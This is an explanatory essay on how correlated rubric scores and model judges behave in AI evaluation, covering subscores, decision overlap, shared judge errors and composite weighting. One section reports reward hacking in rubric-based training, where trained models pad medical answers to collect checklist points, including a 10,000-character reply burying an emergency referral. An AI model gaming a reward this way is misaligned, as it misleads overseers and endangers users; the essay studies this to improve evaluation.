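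Rubric scores may pass more often than the subscores in the earlier survey did. Most of the tests in that survey consisted of questions marked right or wrong, whereas a rubric often has several levels per criterion. Gorney and Sinharay (2024), in *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items*, found that subscores pass more often on tests whose questions have more than two possible marks. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same mark would lose this advantage.

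How a test is divided also matters. Biancarosa, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity*, suggest that topic areas may be a poor basis for subscores. The scores they built from a reading test did help to identify students at risk. By analogy, a second rubric is more likely to add information if its author starts from an outcome that the first predicts poorly than if the author splits "quality" into plausible-sounding parts.

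Two scores can pass a test of distinct constructs and still fail Haberman's test, because the total score predicts each quality better than that quality's own score does. In *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning*, 827 healthcare students answered a questionnaire on their satisfaction with teaching and their confidence in what they had learned. A two-factor model fitted their answers better than a one-factor model. But the total score explained 80% of the variance in satisfaction and 90% of the variance in self-confidence, while each quality's own score explained 71%.

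A measure of something other than quality may overlap less with a quality rubric. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) measured how much text people had to write and read while working with an AI agent, and had a language model score the results. Among travel-planning sessions with the top quality score, this amount ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens (units of text, roughly a short word each), a 70-fold difference that another quality rubric would probably miss.

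### Six criteria for feedback during surgery

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-scored criteria against how trainees responded to 4,210 remarks from senior surgeons during 32 robot-assisted operations. Human annotators had recorded that trainees changed what they were doing after 44% of the remarks and acknowledged 46% aloud.

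GPT-4o both proposed and applied the criteria. In five separate sessions, it read definitions of the outcomes and 50 sample remarks, then suggested qualities that might predict the outcomes, producing 27 candidates in total. The researchers scored every remark on all 27 and grouped the candidates by how similar their scores were, ignoring their names. Sixteen candidates, including "Specificity", "Relevance" and four versions of "Clarity", fell into a single group, which became "Actionability". The other five groups became "Encouragement", "Urgency", "Timeliness", "Clarity" and "Reflection". GPT-4o then scored each remark from 1 to 5 on the final six criteria.

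The average absolute rank correlation between two criteria was 0.26, and the strongest was 0.63, between Urgency and Actionability. The correlations are low partly because the researchers had already merged candidate criteria that scored alike. That is a sensible way to design a rubric, but low correlations would be stronger evidence that the qualities differ if the criteria had been chosen without looking at the scores.

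Kocielnik and colleagues also cite low variance inflation factors as evidence that the criteria are largely distinct. A criterion's factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other criteria predict. The highest factor for GPT-4o was 2.25, which means the other five criteria predicted 56% of that criterion's variance. The usual warning levels of 5 or 10 are meant to flag unstable regressions. Rubrics A and B would have a factor of 2.8, and even a single rubric scored twice with a reliability of 0.85 would have a factor of only 3.6.

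The study's predictions on remarks not used to train its model are better evidence. For pairs of remarks where only one led to a change in behaviour, a model trained on the six scores rated that remark as more likely to do so 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using categories that human experts had assigned to the remarks, such as technical advice or praise, gave 70%, and combining them with the six scores gave 78%. The 95% interval for this 8-point gain was 6.7 to 9.6. For predicting whether the trainer then expressed disapproval, which happened only 85 times, the gain over the expert categories was 2.6 points and could have been zero.

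This establishes that the six scores as a set add information to the older categories. Whether each criterion adds something to the other five is a separate matter, and a regression that included all six gives some indication. It estimated how much the rate of each response changes with one extra point on a criterion, while the other criteria stay the same:

| Criterion | Change in behaviour | Spoken acknowledgement |
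|---|---|---|
| Actionability | +22% | +7% |
| Timeliness | +24% | −12% |
| Urgency | +11% | +2% (not significant) |
| Clarity | −3% (not significant) | +13% |
| Encouragement | −12% | −19% |
| Reflection | −28% | +34% |

Measuring two outcomes helps avoid the problem that Westfall and Yarkoni describe. If two scores are noisy readings of one construct, the ratio between their weights depends only on how noisy each one is, so it should be the same for every outcome. Actionability and Clarity correlate at 0.61, but only Actionability predicts changes in behaviour, while Clarity is at least as good at predicting acknowledgement, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. The evidence is weaker for Urgency and Actionability, because both are associated with more changes in behaviour and Urgency has no clear relation to acknowledgement. The same check would work for A and B if the evaluator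 recorded two outcomes, such as whether users succeeded and whether they came back.

Kocielnik and colleagues then had two open models apply the finished rubric. The figures for predictions come from a simpler version of the prediction model, with 50% as chance:

| Scoring model | Predicting a change in behaviour | Predicting acknowledgement | Average agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 69.2% | – |
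| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.7% | 69.9% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Next | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.60 |

The agreement column is a weighted kappa averaged over the six criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For Timeliness alone, kappa was only 0.38 for Mistral and 0.26 for Qwen. The three models predicted the trainees' behaviour about equally well but disagreed about which remarks were timely. A set of scores can help predict an outcome even when judges interpret one of its criteria differently, so good prediction by the whole set does not show that each criterion measures the quality it is named after.

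## Can strongly correlated rubrics lead to different decisions?

Evaluators often use scores to make decisions, such as which answers are good enough to publish. Two rubrics that correlate at 0.80 can lead to different decisions about many answers, because the correlation depends mostly on answers that are far from the borderline.

Suppose rubrics A and B both have a mean of 70, a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 70. An answer that scores 45 on both adds 625 to the sum of products used to calculate the correlation, even though it is so far below the pass mark that one rubric is enough to reject it. An answer that scores 69 on both adds only 1.

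About 32 of the 200 answers score between 68 and 72 on A. The line that predicts B from A puts them between 68.4 and 71.6 on B, but the errors still have a standard deviation of 6 points. Within this group, the two rubrics correlate at only about 0.15. The chance that an answer passes on B depends on how far it is above the pass mark on A:

| Score on A | Chance of passing on B |
|---|---|
| 70 | 50% |
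| 75 | 75% |
| 80 | 91% |
| 90 | over 99% |

These chances also depend on how harshly the judge applies B. Subtracting 3 points from every B score would lower the 75% in the second row to 57% without changing r.

### The top tenth

Now suppose the evaluator publishes only the best 20 of the 200 answers. If scores are normally distributed and the rubrics have a correlation of 0.80, about 11 of the top 20 answers on A (56%) are also in the top 20 on B. If the rubrics were unrelated, about two would be.

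The overlap shrinks as the evaluator becomes more selective:

| Answers selected on A | Also selected on B | Also selected on a second scoring with A |
|---|---|---|
| Best 100 | 80% | 82% |
| Best 50 | 68% | 72% |
| Best 20 | 56% | 62% |

The last column assumes a reliability of 0.85, as before. Switching from A to B would replace about nine of the best 20 answers, but scoring the answers again with A would replace seven or eight. An author who reports how many decisions B changes should therefore also report how many change when the judge applies A twice.

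### Fifty-nine passes and 29 acceptances

Asthana and colleagues, who called their two layers of scoring "correlated but not redundant", also report the decisions that resulted. Experts wrote 70 consulting tasks, many with deliberate traps. In one, a policy file lists a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, with an instruction to look up the live price, which was around $620. At the placeholder price, shipping at spot prices looks cheaper than a fixed contract ($8.19 million against $9.90 million). At the live price, it costs slightly more ($9.97 million), so the right recommendation is the fixed contract.

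Three AI research agents (Claude Opus 4.6, o3-deep-research and Gemini 3.1 Pro) attempted every task, which gave 210 responses. An expert marked each response on about 15 pass-or-fail checks and scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision of execution, and format. Correlations between the criteria range from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution). The share of checks passed has a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the five scores. Differences between the agents explain little of this, since the correlation within each agent is 0.75 to 0.77.

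A response counts as accepted if it passes at least 80% of the checks, averages at least 2.5 on the criteria and has no score of 0. Of the 210 responses, 59 passed enough checks, and fewer than half of those were accepted:

| Result on the expert's criteria | Responses |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 29 |
| No score below 2, but the average was too low | 13 |
| One criterion below 2 | 12 |
| Two or more criteria below 2 | 5 |

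The expert's scores therefore reversed 30 of the 59 acceptances that the checks alone would have produced. But a stricter pass mark for the same quality could have the same effect. If both layers measured exactly the same thing with no noise, and 59 responses passed the first layer while 29 passed the second, the table would still show 29 acceptances.

By a rough calculation, a stricter pass mark on the criteria could explain about 12 of the 30 reversals, and a correlation of 0.80, noise included, could explain the other 18. If scores are normally distributed with that correlation, about 41 of the 59 responses would pass both rubrics when the pass marks are equally strict. For only 29 to pass both, about 17% of all responses would have to reach the pass mark on the criteria, compared with 28% on the checks. The calculation also implies that about seven responses passed the criteria but failed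 the checks. If the true number is zero, the criteria alone would give the same decisions as both rubrics together, and the checks would be unnecessary.

The best evidence for separate criteria seems to be the 12 responses with one low score, which was for execution in five, data integrity in four and format in three. These counts don't support Asthana and colleagues' conclusion that dropping the three criteria would have wrongly let all 12 through. A response that scored 1 on format and 2 on everything else would still fail without the format score, because its average would be only 2. One low score also doesn't guarantee rejection under their rule, which requires an average of 2.5. Over five whole-number scores, that takes a total of 13, which a response with four 3s and a 1 reaches.

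The rule also makes decisions sensitive to small differences of opinion, because one point on one criterion separates a total of 12 from 13. Only one expert graded each response, and a different expert checked only whether the grades were defensible, so the study can't show how often a second grader would have made the same decision. Reviewers were told to treat some disagreements between the layers as suspect, such as a low execution score on a response that passed most of the numerical checks. This catches careless grading, but it may also remove real disagreements and raise the 0.80.

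Some figures in the paper's appendices contradict its main tables. The main results give acceptance rates of 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for each of the other two agents, which matches the 29 acceptances. One appendix gives 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4%. These match 4, 4 and 9 acceptances out of 42 responses per agent, and another appendix mentions a total of 17, so the rates probably come from an earlier version with fewer tasks. Several passages also rank Claude first on the composite score, although the tables beside them put it last. The counts of 59, 29 and 12 agree with the main results, but they are somewhat uncertain until the paper is corrected.

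### Reading the disagreements

Counting reversed decisions doesn't show whether they were good ones. For that, someone has to read the answers on which the rubrics disagree.

When each answer is scored once on each rubric, most of a large gap between A and B is noise. In the invented example, only a quarter of the variance in the gaps is repeatable. The ten answers that do best on A relative to B would have an average gap of about 13 points, which would shrink to about 3 if the judge scored them again. Averaging four scorings on each rubric makes more than half of the variance repeatable, and the answers with the largest gaps are then worth reading.

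The evaluator can then take these steps:

1. List the ten answers with the largest gaps in each direction, and remove the scores.
2. Shuffle the 20 answers and have an expert judge each one without knowing which rubric favoured it. The expert's judgments show which rubric was right more often.
3. Reveal the two groups and have the expert describe, in a sentence, what the answers in each group have in common.
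4. Give only that sentence to another person, and have them sort 20 new answers with large gaps. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

The last step matters because people are good at finding patterns in any two piles of answers.

Suppose one rubric scores whether a legal answer reaches the right conclusion, and another scores whether its reasoning supports that conclusion. The scores will correlate strongly, because sound reasoning usually leads to the right conclusion. But some answers will correctly call a contract unenforceable while relying on a statute that no longer applies, and these would score high on the first rubric and low on the second. A lawyer could describe this flaw in one line, and it matters because the same reasoning would give the wrong advice to a client with a slightly different contract. If the lawyer found nothing in common among the answers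 with large gaps between the two scores, the unexplained variance would probably be noise or the judge's quirks.

Asthana and colleagues found a trait of this kind. On a task about delivery riders in India, Claude cited two Stack Overflow questions about data files and a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component. All the links worked, so a check that the sources existed would have passed them. In response, the researchers added a check that each cited website is on the task's list of allowed sources.

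They also had a language model sort the experts' comments into eight kinds of failure, such as fabricated data or a missed trap. This is a weaker method than blind reading, because the experts wrote those comments to justify scores they had already given. Labels from a simple keyword search for the same eight kinds overlapped with the model's labels by only about a third.

### When training breaks the correlation

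A correlation describes only the outputs used to compute it. If an evaluator generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score on A, the line predicts that the chosen answers will be about 25 points above average on A and 20 above average on B. That prediction holds only if the top-scoring answers are good for the same reasons as the others. Training a model to score well on A is riskier, because the model can learn to produce kinds of answers that weren't among the original 200.

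Developers do train models this way, using reinforcement learning. A judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. The reward was a weighted sum of the checklist items each answer satisfied. A separate judge then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" uses the benchmark's question-specific checklists, which are much like those in training. "Appropriateness" uses criteria that were not part of training and that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

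| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the checklist items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When the user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in text. Two judges from different developers also compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

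The third and fourth rows show that part of the damage came from how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward, since the checklist items were the same. When the reward is a sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy items. But no version recovered the untrained model's 54.1. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely helped, leaving appropriateness at 27.1.

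The two measures can also improve together. Training the same model to imitate example answers, with no rubric score as a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also raised HealthBench coverage. In writing tasks, even the summed reward improved appropriateness. We can't tell from a correlation measured before training whether the two measures will diverge.

A test that needs no training gives some warning. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by about one point, so the reward barely reflected the missing advice. An evaluator could make the same edits to see which shortcuts rubric A rewards and whether rubric B penalises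 them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) had found a similar reversal earlier in the year. Some of it came from weak judging. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for medical answers, the share of newly credited items that three much stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the rubric itself was still a problem. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

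The same judges rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. On ordinary answers, completeness and correctness could well have been strongly correlated, and one could have seemed a fair substitute for the other. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that they diverged because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. They present this as a plausible explanation, since they didn't train on a rubric with a different balance.

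Scores can also diverge within a single rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the criteria of a chat rubric into five groups and tracked each group's score during training. It then removed from each score the part that the groups listed earlier could predict, leaving something close to rubric-specific variance. As the total score rose, this remainder fell for factual reliability and communication style. The model was listing redundant material to satisfy more criteria, and its answers became less concise.

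Xia and colleagues then changed the reward so that answers competed within each group separately, with every group weighted equally. The total rubric score rose at about the same rate as before, but the average chat benchmark score late in training was 72.5, compared with 67.4 under the earlier reward. In medicine, where the criteria were already spread more evenly, the gain was only 1.9 points. So an overlapping rubric that adds little when predicting an outcome may still be worth keeping in training, because it limits what the model can gain by sacrificing the quality that the rubric measures.

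Evaluators who train on A should therefore keep measuring B on new outputs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two judges scored the model every 20 training steps. The score from the judge that supplied the reward kept improving, while the score from a stronger judge rose and then fell. Both scores rose early in training, so a correlation measured then would have suggested that one judge was enough.

Optimisation can make measures of rubric quality misleading in the same way. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, for instance by deleting criteria or making the wording vague, and checked how 17 measures of rubric quality responded. One measure, weighted relevance, uses a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.5, to rate how well each criterion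 fits the task's objectives, then averages the ratings over the criteria.

Merging criteria made the rubrics worse but raised their weighted relevance by 1.5 standard deviations, and merging more criteria raised it further. For example, if a task has three equally important objectives and a rubric has one criterion for each, every criterion covers a third of the task, and the average relevance is one third. Merging them into a single criterion raises the average to 1, although the rubric covers the same objectives and can no longer give credit for meeting two out of three. Anyone who generated rubrics to maximise this measure would end up with long compound criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

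Grouping the checklist items helped in the medical experiment, but that study used the score as a training reward, while this one used it to measure quality. A compound criterion hides which part of an answer failed, which makes quality harder to measure, but it also stops a model from collecting points for the easy parts, which is useful in training. Merging too many items can still hurt training. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduced the whole medical checklist to one yes-or-no item, about two-thirds of the sets of answers used for training received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

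### The omission test

In an omission test, the evaluator removes one rubric from the composite and checks how much the ranking changes. The test requires no new scoring, and published results often suffice.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VAHBench*, had AI agents produce short drama series from written briefs. Their composite multiplies a score for completeness (how much of the requested footage the agent really delivered, without loops or frozen frames) by scores for basic quality and for the reliability of the process. Here are the six general-purpose agents, each averaged over four underlying models:

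| Agent | Completeness | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.81 | 0.51 | 47.9 |
| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.46 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.48 | 0.57 | 30.7 |
| OpenSquilla | 0.46 | 0.41 | 24.3 |
| OpenClaw | 0.22 | 0.64 | 14.2 |
| Codex | 0.14 | 0.62 | 8.5 |

Ranking the six agents by quality alone moves OpenClaw and Codex from the bottom of the composite ranking to the top. Leaving out completeness would reward agents that delivered a few good clips and skipped most of the series. Ranking by completeness alone gives the same order as the composite, so a reader who cares only about the order of these six could leave out quality. Completeness varies sixfold between these agents, while quality varies much less and has a smaller exponent in the formula.

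The ranking moves so far in this table because completeness and quality are negatively related. When rubrics A and B correlate at 0.80, the shift is small simply because the average of A and B already contains A. That average correlates with A at √((1 + 0.80) / 2) = 0.95, so dropping B reverses only about 10% of pairs of answers. This 10% doesn't establish whether B is redundant, because if B were replaced by a second scoring on A, dropping that scoring would reverse about 9% of pairs. The test is informative only when dropping B moves the ranking clearly more than dropping a repeat of A would.

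Whether two correlated rubrics lead to different results also depends on the decision being made. In the consulting benchmark, the agents rank in the same order on the checks alone (o3 60.2%, Gemini 58.2%, Claude 48.6%) as on the expert's criteria alone (1.89, 1.68 and 1.55 out of 3). Asthana and colleagues varied the weight of the checks in the composite from about 20% to 50%, and the order never changed. Dropping the rule that a single 0 means rejection would not change which responses are accepted, because all 57 responses with a 0 also failed on other grounds. But dropping all five of the expert's criteria would raise the number of accepted responses from 29 to 59. The checks alone are therefore enough for choosing between the three agents, but deciding which reports to send to a client would require either the expert's scores or a stricter pass mark on the checks.

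## Do two correlated scores count as two pieces of evidence?

How much a second good score should increase trust in an answer depends on whether the two scores tend to be wrong together. An error here is any gap between a score and the quality the evaluator wants to measure, whether it comes from noise, the judge's taste or a badly written criterion.

### Counting independent measurements

Suppose k scores measure the same quality, each has an error variance of 1, and the errors in any two scores correlate at r.

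1. The sum of the errors has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r.
2. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average score, (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.
3. The average of n scores with unrelated errors has an error variance of 1/n.
4. The two averages are equally precise when n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Two rubrics whose errors correlate at 0.80 provide as much evidence as 2 / 1.80 = 1.11 independent measurements. Adding more rubrics with the same correlation can raise this effective number to at most 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

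| Correlation of errors | Two scores | Five scores | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | none |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which describes the upper limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, say an extra correlated expert adds "usually very little".

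### Correlated scores with unrelated errors

This formula uses the correlation between the rubrics' errors, but the 0.80 between rubrics A and B is the correlation between their scores. Scores also correlate because both rubrics respond to real differences in quality. For example, two wordings of one accuracy rubric, each with a reliability of 0.80, can correlate at 0.80 even though their errors are unrelated. The two wordings then count as two full measurements.

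The correlation between scores can still be used to calculate how much averaging them improves prediction. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1978 formula by Robin Hogarth for how well the average of several judges predicts an outcome. Squaring it shows that averaging k scores multiplies the variance explained by k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is now the correlation between the scores. For A and B the factor is 1.11, which is the earlier rise from 36% to 40% in predicting users' success. This calculation doesn't show whether A and B share errors.

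Evidence on this comes from a study of the criteria inside single rubrics. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 pass or fail 48 answers to each question on every criterion of that question's checklist, one criterion per request. They then fitted a model from educational testing, in which each answer has a single quality value and its chance of passing any criterion rises with that value. Across four collections of rubrics, this one value accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. (They measured dependence by mutual information, which is how much one verdict reduces uncertainty about another.)

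Pairs of criteria correlated only 0.04 to 0.12 on average, but weakly correlated criteria can add up to strongly correlated rubrics. If two checklists have 30 criteria each, and every pair of criteria correlates at 0.12 because of one underlying quality, the two totals correlate at 0.80. The checklists' errors are still unrelated, so the second checklist doubles the evidence about that quality.

In the same study, however, 18.5% of the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording were more alike than the fitted quality could explain, compared with 11.2% expected by chance. Pairs with the least similar wording showed no excess. This suggests that criteria that nearly repeat each other sometimes share errors as well. The fitted quality also comes entirely from GPT-5.5's verdicts, so it may include that model's general impression of an answer. Thirty verdicts can measure that impression very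 precisely without showing whether it is right.

### A second rubric or a second judge?

The earlier example with two judges divided the variance of a score into quality (40%), the judge's general impression (40%), a rubric-specific part (5%) and noise (15%). If the evaluator wants to know the quality that both judges see, the other 60% is error. How much of that error a second score shares depends on who gives it:

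| Second score, added to judge 1's score on A | Correlation of errors | Effective measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 scores A again | 45 / 60 = 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Judge 1 scores B | 40 / 60 = 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Judge 2 scores A | 5 / 60 = 0.08 | 1.85 |
| Judge 2 scores B | 0 | 2.00 |

A second judge adds far more evidence than a second rubric from the same judge. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) found a similar pattern among human experts estimating correlations. Averaging over several experts usually improved the estimates much more than averaging over several methods used by one expert.

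The figure of 1.85 assumes that the two judges share no bias. If 10 of the 40 points attributed to quality actually come from both judges' preference for long answers, the figure falls to 1.65.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, two judges are worth 1.44 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth fewer than 2.6.

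The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). A panel with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

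Kohli tried several remedies. Excluding one unstable method, statistical methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46. Using judges from different developers helped little, since errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers.

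Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and nine models could sensibly side with the human minority on the same pair. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Judging sentence pairs is also very different from scoring with rubrics, but on a closer task, choosing the better of two AI answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

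*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested newer judges on real rubrics, including decision models, which return a probability for each permitted score and write no text. Their most confident errors were usually ones that language models also made, despite the difference in design. On the 84 most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, three language models had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

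Human disagreement again explains part of the result. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Combining several judges into a jury by taking their median score made little difference, and no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member.

### When one model wins on both rubrics

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 200 questions, and X's average is higher by two standard errors on A and also on B. Either result alone has z = 2, which corresponds to p = 0.046. Someone who treats the two results as independent would add the z-values and divide by the standard deviation of the sum:

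z = (2 + 2) / √2 = 2.83, or p = 0.005.

If the errors in the two results correlate at 0.80, the sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.80 = 3.60, so

z = 4 / √3.60 = 2.11, or p = 0.035.

The win on B makes the evidence for X only slightly stronger than the win on A alone.

This calculation should use the correlation between the errors in the two estimated leads, which are the chance differences between X's lead on these 200 questions and its lead on all questions of this kind. To estimate that correlation, the evaluator subtracts Y's score from X's on each question, once for A and once for B, and correlates the two columns of 200 differences. The correlation across models' average scores is the wrong one to use because it mostly reflects some models being better than others at nearly everything. If the differences correlate at 0.50, the combined result is z = 2.31.

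Correlated errors also make a split result more informative. Suppose X leads Y by two standard errors on A and ties on B, and the two leads have the same standard error in points. The difference between the leads has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.60 = 0.40, so z = 2 / √0.40 = 3.16. With independent errors, z would be 1.41. The split is therefore strong evidence that X's advantage is larger on A than on B, because positively correlated errors rarely produce a gap this large.

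Standard errors cover only chance, so none of these z-values allows for a judge that likes X's writing style and inflates both leads.

### Double counting in a composite

A composite can count the same strength twice. Suppose an evaluator adds a third rubric, C, which is unrelated to A and B, and gives all three equal weight. With each score scaled to a variance of 1:

1. The sum A + B + C has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.80 = 4.60 and a standard deviation of 2.14.
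2. A shares 1 + 0.80 = 1.80 with the sum, so its correlation with the composite is 1.80 / 2.14 = 0.84. The same holds for B.
3. C shares only its own variance with the sum, so its correlation is 1 / 2.14 = 0.47.

The squared correlations with the combined score are 70% each for A and B and 22% for C. Although C has a third of the weight, a model or answer can rank near the top with a mediocre score on C.

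Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weight on each. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.70 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

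Unequal spread has a similar effect. In another version of the example, the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching for 1.6%. Likewise, if a judge gives nearly every answer the same mark for usefulness, usefulness will have almost no effect on the composite, whatever its official weight.

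Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' influence. Often no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance, because of how the components correlated. Such a set does exist for rubrics A, B and C, since weights of 26%, 26% and 47% give each rubric a correlation of 0.69 with the composite.

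Double counting changes rankings in practice. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. Two pairs of tests ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Replacing each pair with its average moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places. GPT-4o rose nine places, and a model specialised for robotics fell nine. Merging any two pairs of tests would move some models, so the high correlations don't explain all of this movement.

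Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found the same problem in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of models by their average score on six tests. Two of the tests, one of reasoning puzzles and one of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.96, and both counted in full. When Sha and Zhao varied the tests' weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. They also calculated an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 when all scores vary along a single line and 6 when six equally variable scores are unrelated. The leaderboard's value was 1.7. By the same formula, A, B and C would come to 2.1.

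There is a reasonable defence of equal weights. They let one extra point on C make up for one lost point on A, as the evaluator promised. If users need answers that are both accurate and useful, the correlation between the two is no reason to value either less. The defence fails when A and B measure the same quality, because that quality then gets two-thirds of the weight without the evaluator having decided on it. The corrected correlation of 0.94 puts A and B close to this case. Navasardyan and Davtyan are similarly cautious and do not present their merged ranking as the correct one.

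### When a second correlated score is worth its cost

A second score still averages out noise, even when it shares most of its errors with the first. If errors correlate at 0.80, scoring all 200 answers on B as well as A makes the comparison of X and Y as precise as scoring 222 answers on A alone. Adding 22 questions is cheaper when questions are easy to come by, but when an expert needs hours to write each one, as in the consulting benchmark, it is cheaper to have a language-model judge score the existing answers on B.

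The gain in precision rarely changes a verdict, though, because only results already close to the threshold would cross it. With the same lead on both rubrics, adding B raises a lead of 1.0 standard error to 1.05 and a lead of 1.9 to 2.0.

The stronger reason to collect a second score is that it can expose a fault peculiar to one rubric or judge, and high correlation makes such a fault easier to spot. If scores on A and B each have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.80, the gap between an answer's two scores has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Ordinary scatter would produce a gap of 25 points or more in fewer than one in fifty batches of 200 answers. A gap that large is therefore worth checking, because it may come from a loophole in A that awards points for naming a treatment without explaining it. If the rubrics were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the gap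 would be 14 points, and about 15 answers in every batch would have gaps that large by chance.

A second score can expose only the faults it doesn't share with the first. Using the same judge with rubric B can reveal a loophole in rubric A, but not the judge's bias toward confident prose. Using a different model with rubric A can reveal the first model's quirks, but the studies of shared errors suggest that the second model will miss many mistakes because it makes them too. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposes auditing model judges with fixed rules, such as whether an answer keeps to a word limit or whether its final number is correct. These rules don't have a language model's biases and take very little compute, but they cover only the parts of quality that a program can check.

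For everything else, human scores on a sample are the best check. Kohli estimated that ten human votes on a sentence pair are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice what the nine models' votes are worth. An evaluator with a fixed budget could run one good judge on all 200 answers and spend the money a larger panel would cost on having experts score 30 or 40 of them. Kohli's figures support a small panel, since five judges provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did.
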